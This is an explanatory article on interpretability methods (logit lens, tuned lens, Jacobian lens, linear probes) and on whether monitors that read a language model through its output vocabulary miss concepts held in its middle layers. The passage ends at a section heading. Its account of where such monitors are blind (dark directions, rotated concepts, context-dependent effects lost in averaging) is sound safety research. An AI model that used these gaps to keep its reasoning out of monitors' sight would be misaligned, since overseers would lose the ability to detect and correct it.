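# Whether monitors that read a language model's output layer can miss concepts held only in its middle layers

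## How a model turns its internal state into words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Between input and output, the model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. These can encode a lot of information that never appears in the text, such as that a question is a trick or that an answer is false. Safety researchers therefore build monitors, which are programs that check a running model's text or activations and raise an alarm when they look wrong.

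Some monitors interpret a model's activations with the same matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. This produces results in ordinary words, but the monitor may miss a concept if the middle layers hold it in a form to which the matrix hardly responds.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) studies counting errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates at each position.

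Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ, leaving out normalization, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

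so the vector at any depth equals the vector for the original token plus everything that the layers so far have added. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the next-token prediction can be computed from it in one step.

That step begins with a final normalization, which rescales the vector to a roughly standard size. Llama and Qwen models divide it by the root mean square of its coordinates; the older Pythia models also subtract the mean. The model then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the unembedding:

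logits = W_U norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or score, is the dot product of its row with normalized h, computed by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

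The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At each step, it computes the probabilities directly from only the vector at the newest position.

### Concept directions, probes and vocabulary readouts

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept direction is a direction in the residual stream along which the activation varies with the concept. A common way to find it is to average the activations over sentences that express the concept, then subtract the average over matched sentences that do not.

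Not every concept has such a direction. For instance, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim that a concept has a direction has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for classifiers of the form softmax(Wh + b), which they fitted to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without changing the network. A successful probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from an activation, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from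 the model using that concept to produce its output. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention, such as steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to see how behaviour changes.

A vocabulary readout is any method that interprets an activation by passing it through the unembedding. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's activations. Later variants first correct for the change in representation between that layer and the last.

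A probe and the unembedding both take weighted sums of the same coordinates. A probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples of a concept, so they can match whatever direction the concept occupies. Training on next-token prediction sets the unembedding's weights, which stay the same whatever concept is being monitored. A vocabulary readout therefore works well only on output-aligned directions, meaning those that the unembedding turns into a clear change in the scores of tokens that name the concept.

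### An example with three coordinates

Take a model whose residual stream has three coordinates and whose vocabulary has three words, and ignore normalization. Suppose the third coordinate carries the concept "the user is being misled", positive when this is so and negative when it is not. The rows of the unembedding are:

- yes: (1, 0, 0.01)
- no: (−1, 0, −0.01)
- maybe: (0, 1, 0)

For the state (2, 1, 5), the logit of "yes" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 5 × 0.01 = 2.05. The logit of "no" is −2.05 and that of "maybe" is 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 73% for "yes", 1% for "no" and 26% for "maybe". For the state (2, 1, −5), the logits are 1.95, −1.95 and 1, and the probability of "yes" is about 71%.

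A probe with just the weights (0, 0, 1) and a threshold at zero can easily separate the two states, which lie ten units apart on the probe's scale. Someone who sees only the output gets "yes" at 73% or "yes" at 71%, a gap that small changes in the first two coordinates would easily outweigh. Making the 0.01 larger would not help much, because the vocabulary has no word for "misleading" and the concept would appear only as a higher probability of "yes".

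Real unembeddings also respond very unequally to different directions. A standard technique called singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how much a step of fixed length along each one changes the logits. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, called the bottom 5% of directions "dark". In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about the last dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. The model has far more tokens than coordinates, so the unembedding could have used every direction, and training seems to have left these nearly unused for a purpose.

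### How a concept can act without being read

A concept in the middle layers can influence behaviour in three ways. It can persist to the last layer, later layers can convert it into something else, or attention can carry it to later positions.

The simplest mechanism is persistence. Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. Even a direction to which the unembedding gives little weight can therefore change the most likely word when two words have similar scores. If the states in the example were (1, 1, 5) and (1, 1, −5), "yes" would beat "maybe" 1.05 to 1 in the first state and lose 0.95 to 1 in the second, so the concept would change the most likely word.

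Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found the same pattern in ten open models. Xu took the 5% of directions that move the logits least and replaced the last-layer vector's component there with its average value. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average, because these directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidate tokens. Directions that barely move the logits can therefore still affect the output, though the total change in prediction exceeded that from the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

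Normalization, which the example left out, gives a persisting concept another way to affect the output. Dividing each state by its root mean square before applying the unembedding gives "yes" a probability of 66% for (2, 1, 0), but only about 50% for (2, 1, 5) and 49% for (2, 1, −5). A large third coordinate makes the vector longer, so normalization shrinks the other two coordinates and makes the model less certain. The sign of the third coordinate has almost no effect. Stolfo and colleagues showed that some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding ignores. Through the same effect of normalization, these neurons lower the model's confidence while rarely changing its top choice.

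A model can convert a middle-layer concept into something else before it reaches the output, because the unembedding is only one of many components that read the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how each attention head and MLP neuron has its own weights and responds to its own directions. The unembedding reads the stream only after the last layer. A direction that has little effect through the unembedding may be a strong input to an MLP in layer 20. That MLP could respond to "the user is being misled" by adding a push towards a reassuring tone, and the output would then carry the tone but not the concept that caused it.

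Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, provide evidence that the middle layers use "dark" directions, which the unembedding barely reads. They gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradicted well-known facts and shuffled the dark components of the residual stream between positions in layers 20 to 23, leaving the first token alone. The shuffle reduced the rate at which the model favoured the passage's answer from 88% to 22%. A control shuffle in other directions, matched for general damage to the model's predictions, left the rate at 81%. The dark shuffle had little effect on factual questions with no passage. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was much smaller, with the rate falling from 83% to 65%. Because the altered components can also persist to the final layer, the experiment does not prove that the whole effect came from later layers converting them into directions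 the unembedding reads. But a loss so specific to the use of context is hard to explain by the unembedding alone.

The attention route matters most for monitoring, because a concept can influence later positions through it without reaching the last layer at the position where it arose. Attention in any layer reads the previous layer's output at the current and earlier positions. No layer follows the last, so no attention head reads the last layer's output. Apart from the chosen tokens, all information that passes from one position to a later one must therefore come from earlier in the network.

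In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in Gemma4-12B, a 48-layer model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions at layer 43, at the last prompt position, that carry the answer. Swapping two problems' coordinates along all 22 usually swapped the model's answers. Nine of the directions align with the unembedding rows of the ten digits, and the other 13 are hidden directions at right angles to those rows. Swapping coordinates along the 13 hidden directions alone produced the other problem's full answer in only 3% to 6% of cases.

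The hidden directions largely determined the second digit. The researchers set the nine visible directions to one number, such as 52, and the 13 hidden ones to another with the same first digit, such as 57. The probability of the correct first digit stayed at about 0.96. Once the model had that digit, its top choice for the second matched the hidden number in 77.6% of cases. At the new position, the effect was nearly absent from the digit directions at layer 44 and appeared at layer 45, after attention had read the altered position. So attention carried the number forward, and later layers converted it into a digit. The result is limited evidence about hidden concepts in general, because layer 43 is close to the end of the network and the 13 directions are hidden only from the digits, so they may still change the scores of other tokens.

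Training on next-token prediction can produce features that the next token does not need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the training signal into three parts. The first comes from the prediction at the same position. The second comes from errors at later positions and flows back through attention, which trains the model to compute information early. The third arises because the same weights operate at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, they studied how the model represents squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. The first part of the signal made no clear contribution to those representations, but the other two did.

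It is less certain how much models prepare for later tokens in ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models without letting gradients from later positions reach earlier ones. They found clear evidence on an artificial task that models compute features specifically for later use. Their results on natural language fitted better with the explanation that the features most useful for the current token are also useful for later ones, although preparation increased with model size.

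### Three meanings of "only in the middle layers"

When researchers report that a concept appears only in a model's middle layers, they may mean any of three things. The concept may fade before the last layer. It may survive in a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output. Or the layers may rotate it into another direction, so a tool built for the old direction no longer detects it. The example shows how these differ if the states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) now belong to a middle layer, again without normalization, and the remaining layers produce one of the three outcomes.

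| What happens to the concept | Last-layer states: misled / not misled | "Yes" at the output | New probe on the last layer | Middle-layer probe reused on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | (2, 1, 0) / (2, 1, 0) | 72% / 72% | fails | fails |
| Survives, barely read | (2, 1, 5) / (2, 1, −5) | 73% / 71% | works | works |
| Rotates | (2, 5, −1) / (2, −5, −1) | 5% / 98% | works | fails |

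The middle-layer states are the same in all three rows, so a probe on that layer always detects the concept and the logit lens on that layer always misses it.

If a concept fades before the last layer, monitors that read only that layer will miss it, even if they use probes. A later layer can cause fading by writing the opposite of what an earlier layer wrote. The survey by Lee and colleagues suggests that some fading is common. For sentiment and toxicity, probes and steering work best in the middle layers and less well after them, and in one 28-layer model the best layer for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy was the fifteenth. These declines don't show that the concepts disappear, however, and a weaker probe may still be accurate enough to raise an alarm.

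Evidence from vocabulary readouts is harder to interpret. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Their readout showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the final few layers, where it switched to the next token. Because the readout itself uses the unembedding, it cannot show whether those concepts had faded or had moved to a part of the internal state that the unembedding does not read.

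If a concept survives in a direction that the output layer barely reads, vocabulary readouts miss it, even at the last layer, but probes can still detect it. *RepProbe* (2026), which tested whether video models can count repeated actions, is a clear example because its probe used the same vector from which the model produced its answer. On real videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 7.88 on average, and the probe's by 3.05. Garcia's counting study also supports this, since a probe at the last layer of Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect, but that probe used the positions of the counted items rather than the position that produces the answer.

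A probe trained on one layer fails on another if the concept's direction rotates between them. The logit lens also fails, because it works only if directions mean the same thing at every depth. A readout at the last layer may recover the concept, as in the table, but only if the rotation ends in a direction aligned with the output. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this rotation for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it takes shape was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. Repeated estimates at a single layer agreed at 0.970, so noise cannot explain the rotation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar drift in steering directions, with cosines of about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to chance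 between layers eight apart.

Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so a low cosine between layers could mean either that a single signal rotated or that later layers computed a new version of the concept while the old one faded. Henry also did not follow the directions all the way to the output.

Two tests can distinguish these cases at a given position. The first is to train a new probe on the last layer. If it fails, the concept has faded, or at least no longer has a linear form. If it works, the second test is to apply the middle-layer probe to the last layer without retraining it. If that probe also works, the concept's direction survived; if not, the direction probably rotated. Neither test can rule out that attention had already carried the concept to a later position, so the concept may have influenced the answer even if a monitor finds nothing at one token's last layer.

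## Reading the middle layers through the output vocabulary

The three best-known vocabulary readouts are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. All three have the same form:

readout(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(M_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position, M_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ is a constant vector. The matrix and vector replace all the layers between ℓ and the output, and the lenses differ only in how researchers choose them. Every lens ends with the unembedding, so the result is a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary.

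In the three-coordinate example, suppose the state (2, 1, 5) belongs to a middle layer, and the later layers subtract 0.8 times the third coordinate from the first. The third coordinate still carries the concept "the user is being misled", so these layers make the model less likely to answer "yes" when the concept is present. The final state is (−2, 1, 5), which gives logits of −1.95 for "yes", 1.95 for "no" and 1 for "maybe". The model answers "no" with a probability of 71%.

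### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the activation as it is, so M_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2. The readouts from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became words of roughly the right kind, then moved closer to the model's final prediction. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an early readout was "oreceptor", and the readouts from later layers settled on "oregressive".

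A model could rotate its residual stream at every layer, which could make its middle layers unreadable through the output vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons models mostly don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the existing coordinates is easiest to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The post cautions that the logit lens reveals only part of the information in the activations.

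The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. In the example they do add something, so the lens gives "yes" at 73% for a state that the later layers turn into "no". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports serious failures in real models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

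Even where the readouts look sensible, they can systematically favour some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages from the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues think the lens is biased because the later layers add a vector whose average is not zero, and because activations at different depths vary along different directions, a few of which have very large values.

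### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both problems. It has a trained matrix A_ℓ and a trained constant b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The model stays frozen during training. For each layer, training starts from the identity matrix and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and requires no labels, because the model's own output is the target.

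The tuned lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens in all the model families the researchers tested, and with much less bias. They also checked whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. When they removed the directions that most affected the lens, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately.

But matching the output is a poor goal for finding out what a middle layer contains, because the lens can use anything that predicts the answer, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose the second coordinate is always a fifth of the third in the training text of the three-coordinate model. A tuned lens that subtracts four times the second coordinate from the first would then fit perfectly. But it would output "no" for the state (2, 1, −5), for which the model outputs "yes" with 99% probability.

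### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, based their lens on cause and effect instead of prediction. Adding a vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t causes a change that spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position t and later positions. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t′ is approximately δ multiplied by the Jacobian matrix, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t. Each entry in this matrix gives the change in one coordinate of the final state per unit of change in one coordinate of the middle state.

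A Jacobian from a single prompt mostly reflects how the model uses an activation in that prompt. The J-lens therefore uses an average:

J_ℓ = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average covers every source position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the pretraining data. Including later positions matters because attention can carry a concept forward to a position where the model outputs it. The top tokens are the ones an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognize danger, stresses that the readout is therefore not a prediction of the next token.

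Computing the matrices takes one backward pass through the model for each residual-stream coordinate and each prompt. A readout then takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues found that the results changed little when they varied the details of the method, and ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

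In the three-coordinate model, the rows of J_ℓ are (1, 0, −0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the unembedding by J_ℓ gives one direction in the middle layer for each token, called a J-lens vector:

- yes: (1, 0, −0.79)
- no: (−1, 0, 0.79)
- maybe: (0, 1, 0)

For the state (2, 1, 5), these equal the model's final logits, so the J-lens correctly gives "no" a probability of 71%. The match is exact only because the example's later layers are linear. In a real model, the Jacobian only approximates the later layers.

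The J-lens amounts to a set of linear probes, one for each token, whose weights come from the model's derivatives rather than from labelled examples. It can respond to a direction that has little effect through the unembedding, provided that later layers convert that direction into tokens. But its readout still doesn't identify the concept in the example. The state (2, 1, 5) has exactly the same J-lens readout as (−1.95, 1, 0), whose third coordinate is zero. Someone who sees only the readout can tell that the model is likely to say "no", but not whether this is because the user is being misled.

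### What averaging removes

Averaging can also hide a strong effect. Suppose the later layers subtract 0.8 times the third coordinate in half of all contexts and add the same amount in the other half. The concept then strongly affects the output in every context, but the two effects cancel in the average, so J_ℓ becomes the identity matrix and the J-lens gives the same "yes" as the logit lens.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe this in general terms. For a direction v of length one, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

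‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final states. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position and close to 0 if the effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence ρ_c(v) measures the same agreement across contexts. The J-lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across later positions and contexts.

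The researchers tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences driven by three hidden variables. When they made the variables differ in one of the three factors, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in nearly every run. They studied only toy models, but the formula follows from the definition of the lens. This is a concern for monitoring when a concept's effect depends on the situation. A model that registers that the user is being misled might respond with reassurance in one conversation and a refusal in another, and an average over both could leave little trace of the concept.

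Two newer variants average less. The J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of these averages. Ostrow and colleagues propose lenses that pick out effects that alternate from token to token, as information about grammar might.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains the J-lens differently, as an approximation to a regression. If y is the average of the present and future final states, the best linear prediction of y from a middle-layer activation h has the slope Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹. Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals this slope when h follows a Gaussian distribution. The J-lens would then closely resemble the tuned lens, but with y as its target instead of the next token's probabilities.

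The equality probably doesn't hold well in practice. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same lemma to motivate another method, acknowledge that the output also depends on more than one activation. Regressing the output on an activation includes the effects of everything that tends to occur alongside it, whereas a derivative holds the rest of the context fixed.

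Using the regression view, Yan and colleagues found that the lens's error in Qwen3-8B grows with distance from the output, which may explain why its readouts from early layers make little sense. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total strength. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of places where an expected intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1. When they kept only the strongest 1%, it fell to 16.5.

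### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected output. The sets cover word association, multi-step factual questions, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. They applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt. They counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into a score with a maximum of 1.

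The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on association and multi-step questions, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for association and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token revealed little.

One multi-step prompt, in which the model had to identify Mars to answer "red", shows why the tuned lens does badly. The J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" further down its list. It is trained to predict the model's output as early as possible, so it skips the intermediate steps.

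The researchers also tested whether the lenses' directions affect the model's output. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept. They then swapped an activation's components along two tokens' vectors, for example to replace one intermediate concept with another. In models of three sizes, swaps using J-lens vectors changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept substantially more often than swaps using the other lenses' vectors.

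How far the lenses agree depends on depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pattern was as follows:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Guesses at the output that hardly depend on the activation | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | The coming output | Some intermediate concepts |
| 62–92% | Increasingly the same concepts as the J-lens | The coming output | Intermediate concepts |
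| Above 92% | The next token | The next token | The next token |

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens only because of its constant b_ℓ. Removing the constant made the two readouts almost identical.

These results are good evidence that the J-lens is the best of the three at finding unspoken steps. They don't show how much it misses, because the researchers chose only intermediate steps that are single tokens, which excluded any concept without a one-token name.

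### The J-space

A model has many more J-lens vectors than its activations have coordinates, so some weighted sum of these vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. This makes the J-space a collection of cones, one for each choice of k vectors, rather than a flat subspace. The part of an activation that belongs to the J-space is the point in these cones nearest to the activation.

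The researchers chose k, the number of vectors, by adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median k was about 25. They then measured how much more of the activations' variance these vectors explained than the same number of random directions. This excess share varied by layer but never exceeded 10%. For vectors that represent individual concepts, such as the model's average state when someone asks about a given topic, the median share was 6–7%.

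The three-coordinate example happens to give a similar figure. The point in the J-space nearest to the state (2, 1, 5) is about (−1.2, 1, 0.95), which is 1.2 times the vector for "no" plus the vector for "maybe". It accounts for 11% of the state's squared length. The remainder, (3.2, 0, 4.05), contains most of the third coordinate and does not affect any of the three J-lens scores.

The 10% figure is consistent with the J-lens missing many of a real model's concepts, but it doesn't show that the J-lens misses any, let alone 90%. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many simpler parts. Most features lay outside the J-space, but these were mainly low-level ones that track grammar and bookkeeping. Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the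 average Jacobian can explain any share of the variance. And although the J-space part of a concept is small, it affects what the model reports far more than the rest does.

### Limits of the J-lens

The J-lens's most important limit for monitoring is its vocabulary. The lens has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". A reader can often piece these together. A concept is harder to identify when it has no short name and affects many tokens slightly, because no single token stands out.

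Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for other words and adjusted for how the activations vary. On multi-step questions, the J-lens became much worse as the length of the intermediate concept increased from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at each length. But someone has to list the words in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

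They also trained a more compute-intensive "oracle lens", which describes an activation in short phrases. When a user had reported taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen, it produced "this dosage be toxic" before the model had begun its reply. On average, it accounted for 31% of the activation variance at positions in the model's own responses, after activations were rescaled to give all directions equal variance. The 10% figure for the J-space was calculated without this rescaling, so the two are not comparable.

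The J-lens also does not show how the concepts it lists are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has concluded that spiders have eight legs. This could make it hard for a monitor to tell whether "trick" refers to the user's plan, a character in a story or the model's own intentions. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

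In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the J-lens fails to find what is there. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement does not use the J-lens, so it suggests that something in the model changes there. It doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. Yan and colleagues found larger errors far from the output, which is a reason to suspect the lens.

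The division into early and later layers also appears outside Claude. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found it in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. It appeared even when the researchers fitted the lens on a single prompt, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause.

Even in the middle layers, a model can use a concept that doesn't appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. Its predictions matched the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. They also asked it when the events took place, and this time "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The lens showed the concept only when the task called for naming it.

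### Why the J-lens finds intermediate steps

It is somewhat surprising that effects on the output reveal the steps leading up to it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic asked to review the work, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

Earlier research on factual recall suggests that when a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves many facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches his surname, including basketball and Chicago, before the rest of the sentence determines which fact is needed. Many later computations might use the concept "basketball", so storing it in a consistent direction is efficient. One of those uses is outputting the word, so the derivative of the later "basketball" score should point along the direction in which the model stores the concept.

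This also explains part of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. "Basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan" but could plausibly appear a few words later. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of the J-lens, those that ignored later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens.

Nanda contrasts the tuned lens, which uses regression, with a method that uses derivatives. The regression estimates what the model will compute at its final layer when an earlier layer represents basketball, including whatever later layers tend to derive from basketball. The derivative describes which outputs would become more likely if the concept were very slightly stronger, a change too small to set off further steps of reasoning.

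The explanation also implies that the J-lens can miss some concepts. If only one part of the model writes a concept and only one other part reads it, the two parts don't have to use a shared direction, and the concept may never make the corresponding word more likely. Nanda expects the J-lens to help suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour, but he does not expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives.

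### Replications

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used 25 prompts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They had to write new test questions. In the multilingual and misspelling tests, they could both read concepts and swap them. They also counted the association test as a success because related words ranked much higher than others, although the scores were low. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or because Qwen is weaker than Claude.

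The multi-step factual questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer directly was more effective than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris so closely related that changing one also changes the other. The result therefore does not independently support the claim that the lens finds separate steps of reasoning. Nanda considers the core claims replicated overall, though the evidence from Qwen is clearly weaker than the evidence from Claude.

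The Qwen work also illustrates how much the J-lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens when the model read ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in poems. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and they chose the test prompts by hand. If it holds up, a model with an English vocabulary might represent the same uncertainty but have no single token for the J-lens to show.

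An independent test on GPT-2 gave the opposite result for the two lenses. The J-lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium (355 million). Fitting the J-lens on more text did not change the outcome.

The main reason is probably the choice of measure. The GPT-2 test scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own next token, not by whether it revealed unspoken intermediate concepts. Its result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' earlier finding that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Claude, for the same reason that it is better at showing intermediate steps. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, which works reasonably well on it, as Belrose and colleagues note.

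The measure doesn't fully explain the J-lens's worse results, because the lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further ahead, where its use of later positions might have helped. One possible reason is that the lens captures what an activation tends to lead to across many contexts, which may not match the next few words of a particular text.

Small size alone is unlikely to be the cause. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of the original sets of prompts, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 for misspelled words. GPT-2 is even smaller and much older, so the method might still fail on it because of its size or design. Running the same six tests on GPT-2 would help settle the question, if the model can solve the prompts.

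The implementation may also contain a mistake, though the obvious ones seem unlikely. In the GPT-2 test, the derivatives matched numerical estimates, and replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens. Those checks would not catch a poor choice of layers or positions, which can matter. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text in the same test improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although the logit lens still did better. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which accompanies a set of published lenses, describes four failed attempts that all gave plausible numbers. One error, taking a layer's input instead of its output, still produced a matrix with a cosine of 0.96 to the correct one.

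Anyone testing the method can now avoid most of these errors. The *jacobian lens* page on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. According to the page, swaps can easily be too strong in smaller models, and changing fewer layers works better.

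## Concepts that probes find and the output vocabulary does not show

The most direct way to look for concepts that a probe detects and a vocabulary readout misses is to apply both to the same activations. Three studies from 2026 did this on tasks that models often fail: counting animals in a passage, noticing a false claim about a video, and counting letters in a word. All three used the logit lens as the readout and not the J-lens, which might have shown some of what the logit lens missed.

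### Counting animals

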